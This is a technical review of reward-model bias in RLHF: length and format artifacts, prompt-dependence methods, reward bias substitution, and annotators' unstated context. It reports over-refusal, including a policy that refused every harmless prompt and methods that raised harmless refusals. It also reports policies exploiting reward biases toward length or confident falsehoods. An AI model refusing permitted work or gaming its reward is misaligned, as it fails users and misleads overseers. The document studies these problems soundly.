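A policy can learn which prompts a habit suits only if the reward for that habit depends on the prompt. In ordinary training, the prompt often has too little influence on the difference in reward between two responses. Researchers have tried to correct this by adding comparisons, changing which pairs the reward model trains on, and changing the loss. Some methods reduce the effect of particular features on the reward, such as length or bold type, while others try to make the prompt matter more without targeting specific features.

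### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues, whose causal graph separates prompt-driven quality from context-free artifacts, build extra comparisons from the preference data they already have. They shuffle the dataset twice, which matches each prompt with two others at random. The prompt then has six answers: its own chosen and rejected ones, and four borrowed from the other prompts. Six answers make 15 pairs, which they label as follows:

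- If both answers belong to the prompt, the annotators' label stands (1 pair).
- If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins (8 pairs).
- If both answers are borrowed, they tie (6 pairs).

Under "How do vaccines work?", for example, both vaccine accounts beat a borrowed pasta recipe and a borrowed packing list, and the recipe ties with the list. Even the rejected vaccine account wins, because the researchers assume that a language model wrote it for this prompt and that it is at least acceptable. For a tie, the target probability is 0.5, so the loss for a reward gap g is

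loss = −½ log σ(g) − ½ log σ(−g)

which is lowest when g is zero.

A reward that ignores the prompt can't fit these labels. The recipe may be preferred under its own prompt, but both vaccine accounts must score higher than it under the question about vaccines. The borrowed answers also spread artifacts more evenly between chosen and rejected answers. If chosen answers often contain bold type, many rejected answers now contain it too.

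Most of the 14 new pairs per prompt are easy, so the researchers first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of them. They kept the pairs for which its predicted probability missed the target by at least 0.2, which were about a third of those checked. Adding these to the original 700,000 or so pairs brought the total to 2.4 million.

Gemma 2 9B trained as a reward model on this data scored 84.15% on RewardBench, compared with 80.61% for the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on the Chat Hard section rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The researchers also used each reward model to train a policy with DPO. The new reward model's policy averaged 1,723 characters per answer instead of 2,416, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.49% instead of 33.46%. Leaving the ties out of the training data lowered that win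 rate only to 51.73%, so most of the benefit came from the comparisons between relevant and borrowed answers.

### What borrowed answers leave untaught

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the enlarged dataset removes the causal link from artifacts to the preference label. This guarantees little. For example, a reward model could give an off-topic answer 0 points and an on-topic answer 3 points plus half a point per hundred words, so it would still favor longer answers among those on topic.

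| Prompt | Answers compared | Training label | Gap under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 240-word and 80-word vaccine accounts | Longer one wins | 0.8 |
| How do vaccines work? | 80-word vaccine account and a long recipe | Vaccine account wins | 3.4 |
| How do I make pasta? | 240-word and 80-word vaccine accounts | Tie | 0 |
| Briefly, how do vaccines work? | 240-word and 80-word vaccine accounts | No such pair | 0.8 |

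The rule agrees with every label in the table, yet it favors the longer account even when the user asks for a brief one. It doesn't strictly contradict the proposition, because it uses the prompt to check the topic, and the proposition defines an artifact as something that depends on the answers alone. But a policy nearly always writes about what the user asked, so the length bonus would apply to almost all of its answers.

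The augmentation teaches the reward model to prefer relevant answers, but it almost never includes two relevant answers whose ranking reverses when the prompt changes, because a randomly drawn prompt seldom suits either of them. The trained policy's shorter answers and the reward model's greater resistance to a planted opening phrase do show that artifacts lost some of their influence. This is plausibly because favoring longer answers now gives the wrong ranking in many comparisons early in training, before the model can learn the more complicated rule in the table.

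Three other groups have since used the augmentation as a baseline: Mao and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent with ordinary training and with the augmentation.

| Experiment | Average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 80.6 → 84.2 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
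| Mao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 72 → 77 | 50 → 56 | 67 → 75 | 78 → 82 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 83.1 → 84.4 | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 → 82.5 | 63.6 → 71.1 | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 |

Chat Hard is the only section that improved in every experiment. It includes answers that follow a slightly different instruction from the one given, which are similar to the borrowed answers the model is trained to reject. Safety improved in two experiments and got worse in the other two. The labeling rule could do some harm to Safety because it counts a stock refusal borrowed from another prompt as off-topic, even when the request is harmful. The model is then trained to score that refusal below the harmful answer that annotators rejected. None of the groups tested this explanation.

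### Training on pairs the answers alone don't explain

Mao and colleagues change which pairs the reward model trains on at each step, without adding data. They select pairs by the prompt-free gap, the part of the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers that stays the same across prompts. They calculate this gap for each pair in a batch and divide the pairs into a low group and a high group. The model trains on the low group. Pairs in the high group return to the pool, where they get a limited number of further chances to be used.

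In the earlier 80/20 mix of explanation and quick-fact prompts, a model that starts to learn "longer is better" develops a positive prompt-free gap on the 80 explanation pairs and a negative one on the 20 quick-fact pairs. The method then trains mostly on the quick-fact pairs, which weakens the general preference for length. A dataset of only explanation prompts has no counterexamples, so the method can't help there.

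When the reward model was trained on the researchers' dataset, in which the chosen answer was longer in 80% of pairs, the method raised its average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%. Most of the gain came from the ordinary chat and safety categories. Accuracy on Chat Hard, where surface cues are misleading, rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

On their other dataset, where added length requests reverse the original labels, the method reached 51.6%, almost matching the 52.0% of a model that never saw the reversals. Mao and colleagues explain that the method prioritized the original pairs, which are harder to learn than the reversed ones. The recovery could therefore come partly from training less on the reversals. Their plots show positive prompt-related gaps on both kinds of pair, which suggests the model learned something from the added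 requests. However, RewardBench doesn't test whether the model would follow them.

In larger runs on 300,000 ordinary preferences, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B averaged 0.72 with ordinary training, 0.77 with the augmentation of Liu and colleagues and 0.82 with prioritized training. For Mistral 7B, the averages were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75. These runs are the strongest evidence for prioritized training, although they come from the researchers who proposed it.

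The method is as likely to hold back pairs decided by accuracy as pairs decided by length, but holding back the accuracy pairs probably does little harm once the model ranks them correctly.

### Rewriting answers along the qualities that matter

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, lists wanted qualities instead of unwanted features. It asks a language model which qualities should decide between answers, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and assumes that everything else is spurious. It then creates two kinds of training pair. In one, the language model rewrites an answer to make a single quality better or worse, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. In the other, Crome puts two answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them as tied.

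Suppose a rewrite makes an explanation of vaccines clearer but also longer. The clearer explanation is labeled better when the prompt asks about vaccines, but the two are labeled a tie when the prompt asks for a recipe. The tie discourages the reward model from valuing the extra length by itself. This works even if no one notices that the length changed.

The researchers trained on UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite answers. A reward model built on Gemma 2 9B to compare two answers directly scored 81.22% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.54% with the augmentation of Liu and colleagues, and 87.84% with Crome. Nearly all of Crome's lead over that augmentation came from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). On Chat Hard it led by only 1.3 points, and with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model it trailed by 3.3 points. This suggests that the rewritten answers mainly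 taught the model more about quality. Crome still scored 85.15% with rewrites from Gemma 3 27B, a weaker language model.

Like the ties of Liu and colleagues, Crome's ties never reverse the order of a pair, which has one winner under its own prompt and none under an unrelated one. The list of qualities could in principle bring in more context. If a prompt asks for a brief reply, the language model could list concision and pad an answer to make it worse. However, the paper classes length as spurious and doesn't test such cases.

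### Rebuilding the prompt from the answer

The method of Lu and colleagues, published in April 2026, builds a measure of relevance into the loss. It uses their prompt-reconstructing decoder, which they trained on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, written by different sources. The answers to one prompt share its subject but vary in style, so the decoder learns to rely on the subject. A large reconstruction error e means that an answer reveals little about what the user asked. The reward model then trains on

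loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) + k( e(chosen) − e(rejected) ) )

where k sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose the current reward gap is 0.8 and the chosen answer matches the prompt better, making the extra term −0.5. The loss treats the gap as 0.3, so the gradient factor rises from 0.31 to 0.43 and the model learns more from the pair. If the chosen answer matches the prompt worse, the model learns less from it. The effect on the final reward is to subtract k times the error from what ordinary training would have learned.

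For Gemma 2 9B, the new training method raised RewardBench accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each section, from 83.22% to 86.83%. The augmentation of Liu and colleagues reached 85.93%. For the 2-billion-parameter version, the augmentation did slightly better, with 75.51% against 74.54% for the new method. In a further test, the researchers made two longer versions of good answers, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly off it. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version half the time, and the model trained with the new method preferred it 64.2% of the time.

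This method aims to increase dependence on the prompt in general, but it works only through the subject of the answer, so it can't determine which of two relevant vaccine accounts suits a request. It also works against refusals, because a refusal may reveal little about a harmful request while a dangerous answer reveals a lot. Lu and colleagues turned off the extra term for the most extreme cases, about 7% of pairs, but safety accuracy still fell from 89.73% to 88.24%.

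### Downweighting or isolating surface features

DynaCF, a June 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, uses simple rules to neutralize formatting, verbosity, tone and template phrases in the chosen answer while keeping its content. During training, it measures how much each edit changes the reward gap and gives less weight to pairs whose gap changes a lot. If removing bold type shrinks a gap from 0.8 to 0.3, the shift is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much. A pair whose ranking flips loses more weight, down to a minimum of one tenth.

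On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, this method raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 41.3% to 50.0% and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. When the check was run only once, before training, the resulting weights lowered the smaller model's score to 38.5%, because the model had not yet developed the tendencies that the check detects.

DynaCF keeps the prompt fixed, so it doesn't train the reward model to recognize when a prompt calls for a feature. If a user asks for a checklist, turning the list into prose makes the answer worse, and a good reward model should lower its score. DynaCF would treat that drop as evidence of a shortcut and reduce the pair's weight.

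*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* changes the network instead of the data. It splits the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor learns to predict the preference from the other part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. Information that doesn't help predict preferences should therefore end up in the part that the reward doesn't use. No one has to name the unwanted features, but which features count as useful still depends on the labels. If the labels favor longer answers for every training prompt, length predicts the preference and can stay in the part that sets the reward.

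| Method | Needs a list of unwanted features? | What it adds about the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed answers | No | Whether an answer is on topic |
| Prioritized pairs | No | More weight on existing pairs that contradict a prompt-free preference |
| Crome | No, but it needs a list of wanted qualities | Whether an answer is on topic, and which qualities the prompt calls for |
| Prompt reconstruction | No | How well the subject of an answer matches the request |
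| DynaCF | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Split representation | No | Nothing directly |

None of these methods adds pairs in which both answers are relevant and the prompt determines which is better. Reward models improved most clearly at judging such pairs when they were trained on them, as with the preference reversals of Pitis and colleagues or, for word limits, the paired prompts of Cai and colleagues. RewardBench scores can't be used to tell whether the methods in the table produce the same ability, because each pair in the benchmark appears under only one prompt.

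### When correcting one bias creates another

A higher benchmark score also isn't enough to tell how a policy will respond to the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues use "reward bias substitution" to mean a correction that reduces one unwanted feature but moves the policy toward another. Unwanted features tend to occur together, and a reward model may score several of them highly. When a developer penalizes one, the policy can still raise its score by producing the others.

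In their length-penalty experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning on a Skywork reward model's scores, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
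| Accuracy, open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The open questions came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and the policy had to state how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration error is the typical difference between that stated confidence and actual accuracy. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy with the strongest penalty was wrong more often on open questions and slightly more confident. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Accuracy and confidence stayed about the same after training without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change.

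Lamparth and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores to confident wording and that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. They didn't directly test whether the Skywork model's scores drove the policy toward confidence. Most of the growth in overconfidence came from the fall in accuracy, since stated confidence rose by only four points. The result comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The size of the accuracy drop on open questions is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The effects of the weaker penalty were not clear.

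### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, most of them written by other models. Training then steers the policy toward whichever of its own answers the corrected model scores highest. Suppose one test answer in 500 confidently states a falsehood, and the reward model overrates such answers. This error barely affects the reward model's test accuracy, but if the policy starts producing such answers, training could reinforce them until it writes confident falsehoods for many prompts.

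Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed collection can close this gap. They construct four cases with the same test answers, the same original and corrected rewards, and the same true quality for every answer. Only the starting policy differs. After training, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but picks up an unwanted feature, another swaps one bias for another without improving, and the last gets worse. Any score calculated from the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if it uses their true quality.

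A reexamination of a published length correction found a related problem in real reward models. The correction fits a curve to scores and lengths, then subtracts it. Across all the answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length in five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original dependence on length. The correlation within prompts is what matters for best-of-N, which chooses among answers to the same prompt. When each corrected model was used to choose the best of 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose for two models and fell for two.

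The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported the evidence needed to confirm success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two where the drop appeared only in the researchers' own tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't conclusively measure the effect on policy quality.

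The twelve include Crome and the augmentation by Liu and colleagues. For the augmentation, length is the only feature anyone measured in the trained policy's answers, and it is one of the artifacts the method was meant to reduce. Crome's evaluation tracked length and refusals. Best-of-N selection with Crome produced refusals to harmless prompts slightly more often than selection with the ordinary reward model, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The lack of other measurements doesn't show that either method failed.

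### A test on the answers a policy writes

The missing test would apply the original and corrected rewards to the same starting policy, through best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, and compare the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the change in true quality and the change in every other unwanted feature is enough to distinguish the four outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, judging quality with something other than the reward being tested, and repeating the comparison with a second policy from a different model family. Even if the test finds no problem in the tracked features, the policy could still have moved toward an unwanted feature that nobody measured.

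To show whether a method made the reward depend more on the prompt, the test would also have to separate prompts by the kind of answer they call for. The framework compares average changes, which can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose readers want detailed explanations but only 10 words in reply to a question about a date. A correction cuts explanations from 240 words to 160, losing detail readers wanted, and leaves replies about dates at 40 words. With equal numbers of each, average length falls from 140 words to 100, which looks like progress against length bias. Reporting length and quality separately for each kind of prompt would show that the explanations had lost useful detail and the replies about dates were still too long.

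## What context do annotators assume without recording it?

Annotators often choose between two answers by imagining who asked and why, but the dataset records only their choice, so training methods can't restore that context.

### What annotators see and are told

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early RLHF-trained assistant InstructGPT, includes excerpts of the annotation instructions. Annotators saw the text a user had submitted and several outputs, which they judged on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. A good output was not supposed to invent details the user hadn't given, or to assume that "football" meant American football. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked annotators which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. Annotators had to imagine themselves as the user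 to answer, so their own knowledge, country and patience can affect the label. Of the 19 annotators who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

Annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders and follow the instructions both times.

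*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer procedure with more specialized annotators. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared about 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five people judged each pair, rated how much better one response was and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They saw the whole conversation, but the researchers had replaced the assistant's earlier replies with new ones from other models. A user's follow-up could therefore respond to a reply the annotators never saw, although the researchers found that this rarely made a conversation unnatural. Annotators skipped two kinds of requests for which the user's situation matters a great deal: those for medical, legal or financial advice, and those for unsafe content whatever the user's purpose.

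In both projects, annotators learned about the user mainly from the text of the conversation. It seldom shows who is asking, what they already know, why they want the answer or whether they will read it on a phone. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) adds age, location, profession, intended audience and desired level of detail to the list. In that study, three language models agreed that 1,881 of 3,580 prompts from five benchmark datasets, or 53%, needed more context. InstructGPT's annotators marked only about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The two figures measure different things, because a clear question can still leave the reader's expertise unknown.

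### Testing whether a judgment is basic

Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgments suggests a test for any preference label. If one plausible fact would reverse the choice, the judgment is non-basic. An annotator who prefers the 240-word account of vaccines would probably switch on learning that the text must fit on an appointment card, but one who rejects an account because it claims that vaccines kill bacteria directly would keep that preference for almost any user.

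Pitis and colleagues warn that training on non-basic judgments can build the annotators' assumptions into the model. Stating the context makes a judgment closer to basic. For example, "the shorter account is better" holds for nearly everyone once "on an appointment card" is added. They suggest that developers spend some of their annotation budget on specifying context, since one fact about a user can settle many comparisons.

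### One reward for two groups of users

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for any information that affects a preference but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the annotator's identity, the standard the annotator applied or a random lapse of attention. They prove that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning a comparison:

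Borda(A) = average over the other answers B of P(annotators prefer A to B)

If we ignore a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, the loss is lowest when the reward model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the actual average. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted average, so answers that win more often end up with higher scores. This proof assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can take any form, and an equal chance of comparing any two answers.

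Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an assistant that advises college applicants. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families, and the other 20% come from low-income families and could qualify for a Pell Grant, a form of US student aid. The values below are invented.

| Answer | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
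|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| General advice and Pell Grants | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Pell Grants only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The answer that covers both topics has the highest average value, but the reward model scores general advice higher. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so a high-income user's loss of 0.1 counts as much as a low-income user's gain of 0.9. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average-value ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If the prompt stated the family's income, the reward model could learn a separate ranking for each group.

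The ranking also depends on which other answers people compare. If the two groups make up 60% and 40% of users, general advice would win 60% of its comparisons against each of the other two answers. The answer that covers both topics would win 40% against general advice and 100% against the Pell-only answer, an average of 70%. It would therefore rank first, even though most users prefer general advice. If nobody had compared the Pell-only answer, general advice would rank first.

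Ranking answers by average value isn't always better than ranking them by Borda count, because a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome. The two rankings agree when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's value. Many preference datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so the Borda count picks the answer that the majority prefers.

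### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

The researchers ran a test on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether annotators judged a pair by helpfulness or by harmlessness. They trained models on each half of the data and on both halves together, then compared how the models scored a safe and a harmful response to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into breaking its rules.

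| Training data and score | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a score distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the same distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last two rows, the reward model gave each response a range of possible scores, each with a probability. A response that does well by one standard and badly by the other should get a wide range, so judging it by the lowest 1% of that range penalizes it. Scoring responses this way cut the preference for harmful responses by more than half without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

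In another version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness data, 77% with harmlessness data and 53% with both. This suggests that the method detected the missing standard. However, the two halves of HH-RLHF also contain different kinds of prompts, so a reward model can partly infer which standard applied. It can't infer this kind of context from the text when two annotators read the same question with different users in mind.

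### Gaps in safety instructions

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes annotators making their own assumptions. In one experiment, some annotators ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm and favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number. This preference is reasonable for users in the US, but the number would not help someone in another country. The label doesn't record that the preference depends on the user's location, so a reward model could learn to favor the US number everywhere.

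The researchers also asked annotators to collect varied responses to each prompt, but did not specify how many harmless prompts should include a refusal among the lower-ranked responses. As a result, only a third did, and good examples of refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but the first policy trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. The researchers corrected the data by replacing a weaker response to each harmless prompt with a refusal.

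They then tried stating the standards. They split their policy into simple statements, such as whether a reply contains a short apology or judges the user, and had a language model check each one. These checks determined an additional reward during training. In human evaluations, the resulting model refused 3.0% of harmless requests and produced unsafe content in 2.7% of cases. A model trained on the corrected human safety data refused 15.3% of harmless requests and produced no unsafe content. Written rules make the standard easier to inspect and change, but the people who write them can also forget that users live in different countries.

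*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the latitude annotators have in such cases "alignment discretion". It measures how annotators implicitly ranked competing principles in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. In one example, a user complains of tiredness, and the better reply depends on how much weight the annotator gives to referring people to experts.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues tried to recover each annotator's unstated rules from the labels (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026). They took 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's ratings, and compared those rules with ones fitted to experts' ratings. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the task was to judge only the model's reply. Others objected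 when the model changed the subject without refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the instructions didn't rule out either objection.

The rules also differed between groups of annotators. When a model in one conversation suggested tea for a cough, college-educated annotators rated the reply unsafe, perhaps because it could be taken as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less rated it safe. Oesterling and colleagues separate misunderstood tasks, ambiguous policies and differences in values because each needs a different remedy, but they acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to tell apart. For example, clarifying what counts as medical advice means deciding how cautious an assistant should be.

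### Why annotators choose different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two general-purpose datasets that kept every annotator's judgment. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, often assigning several to one pair.

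| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Whether or how to respond on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length and format are among the main things annotators disagree about, and they are also the features whose spread researchers have measured most often. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long, either of which could suit someone. An average preference for longer answers can therefore include both people who want detail and people who don't.

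The percentages are approximate. Three of the researchers checked the categories on 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement with one another was moderate.

Reward models largely failed to reflect these divisions. One model, trained to predict combined ratings on a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34 points, compared with 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. Developers often keep only the majority's choice, which gives a three-to-two split the same label as a unanimous vote, but training on every individual judgment didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that predict a distribution of scores were better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

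### Supplying the missing context

If annotators disagree because they imagine different users, describing the user should bring their judgments closer together. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by adding invented questions and answers to each prompt. For "Is coffee good for you?", these might say that the user has hypertension. They compared three pairs of language models, with either three people or five language models judging each example. The table shows how often a judge agreed with the most common verdict.

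| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Language models | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Language models | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
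| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Language models | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Agreement rose in every row, but among people only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. The measure also overstates agreement, because three people choosing at random would score about 65% to 69% if each called a tie 10% to 20% of the time. Without context, then, people agreed little more often than chance. Even with context, many comparisons were still close calls.

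Context also changed which model won. Without it, human judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 48.8% to 40.2%, and the rest were ties. When both the judges and the models had the context, human judges preferred GPT-4o by 52.8% to 33.0%. Part of that reversal may be due to GPT-4o's skill at using context, since the models' answers changed too. When only the judges had the context, human judges kept the same ranking for all three pairs of models, while language-model judges reversed theirs for all three.

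Malaviya and colleagues also found that judges who were given context cited surface qualities such as style, format and length as reasons 5 to 7 percentage points less often. Missing context may be one source of the length and format preferences that reward models learn. But the people given context had to check each answer against every stated need before judging, which alone could have directed their attention to content.

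Because the researchers invented the context, the experiment doesn't show what annotators had assumed without it. In a further test, they looked for assumptions in the answers instead, by having Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different users. The ratings were highest for Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people. Human ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with Gemini's, from 0.28 for income to 0.65 for age.

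### Noise or missing context?

Developers who average or filter judgments treat disagreement mostly as noise, and people's inconsistency supports this view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, choosing the answer they would prefer to receive, and favored the same answer 68% of the time. Each person judged the same questions in both sessions, so differences between users can't explain the changes.

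Someone with a fixed preference who chose against it at random 20% of the time would show this level of consistency, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people who shared that preference and error rate would also agree 68% of the time. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of about 65% between different annotators, so random error could in principle explain almost all of the disagreement. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and 75 comparisons is a small sample. Slight preferences were also less consistent than strong ones, and a person may imagine a different purpose for the same question on another day.

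Random error is a less convincing explanation for disagreement when annotators hold strong and opposite preferences, as they did for 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Pitis and colleagues stated the context in their preference reversals, and people nearly always agreed with the intended label. The researchers designed those pairs to be easy to judge, so the result shows that stating the context can remove disagreement, but not how much of the usual disagreement it would remove.

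Filtering out disagreement can produce good results on standard measures. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Agreement among the remaining judgments was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with the divided pairs included. Reward models trained on the filtered data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the best earlier result. But RM-Bench mostly tests whether a reward model can recognize the better answer to a given prompt, not whether it adapts to different users.

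*BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, is a clearer example of what filtering loses. Three people judged each case, and the benchmark includes only cases on which all three agreed. It excludes cases such as a distinctive format in a formal message, which some people might find readable and others inappropriate. This makes a model's errors easier to interpret, but in training data the same filter would remove many of the pairs that show where a format preference stops applying.

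## How can preference data record the context a judgement depends on?

Developers can store the context of a judgment alongside the label, but they have to choose how specific that context should be. A more specific context makes two answers easier to compare but is harder to infer for a new request. Pitis and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on a reward model's error.

### Judging the answers and inferring the context

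Suppose a request fits several contexts. For each context z, let p(z) be its true probability given the request, and g(z) the true gap in value between two answers. Let q(z) and h(z) be the reward model's estimates of the same quantities. Averaging over contexts gives

true gap = Σ p(z) g(z)

estimated gap = Σ q(z) h(z)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) h(z) splits the difference into two sums:

true gap − estimated gap = Σ p(z) [ g(z) − h(z) ] + Σ h(z) [ p(z) − q(z) ]

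The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

total error ≤ Σ p(z) |g(z) − h(z)| + Σ |h(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The first term is the error in judging the answers given the context, and the second is the error in inferring the context.

In the earlier example, a nurse needs text for an appointment card. The probability that the nurse wants a summary is 0.8, but the reward model's estimate is 0.4. Each gap below is the value of the 240-word account of vaccines minus the value of the 80-word account.

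| Context | True probability | Estimated probability | True gap | Estimated gap | Judging error | Inference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Full explanation | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Both | | | −0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The reward model ranks the long account first and is off by 0.78, which here equals the bound. If the nurse states that the text must be a summary, the inference error disappears. The estimated gap then becomes −0.6, which is off by 0.2 and gives the right ranking.

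An ordinary reward model doesn't calculate q(z), but the analysis treats it as if it did. The bound can also overstate the harm of a wrong inference. If the long account is preferred by the same margin in both contexts, confusing them doesn't change the gap, but the inference term is still positive.

### Detailed and general contexts

If the data records no context, there is no context to infer, and all the error comes from judging answers to an ambiguous request. At the other extreme, the context could read "The preferred response is" followed by the full text of the best answer. Judging would then be trivial, but inferring the context would require writing the best answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes.

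Their results give the conjecture some support. The Mistral model they fine-tuned on preference reversals did slightly better with a criterion written for the comparison than with a scenario. It did much worse with a general user profile, agreeing with the labels 80.3% of the time. A profile is much less informative about any one comparison, but it applies to all of a user's requests. The profile result is only roughly comparable with the other two because its labels came from a different procedure.

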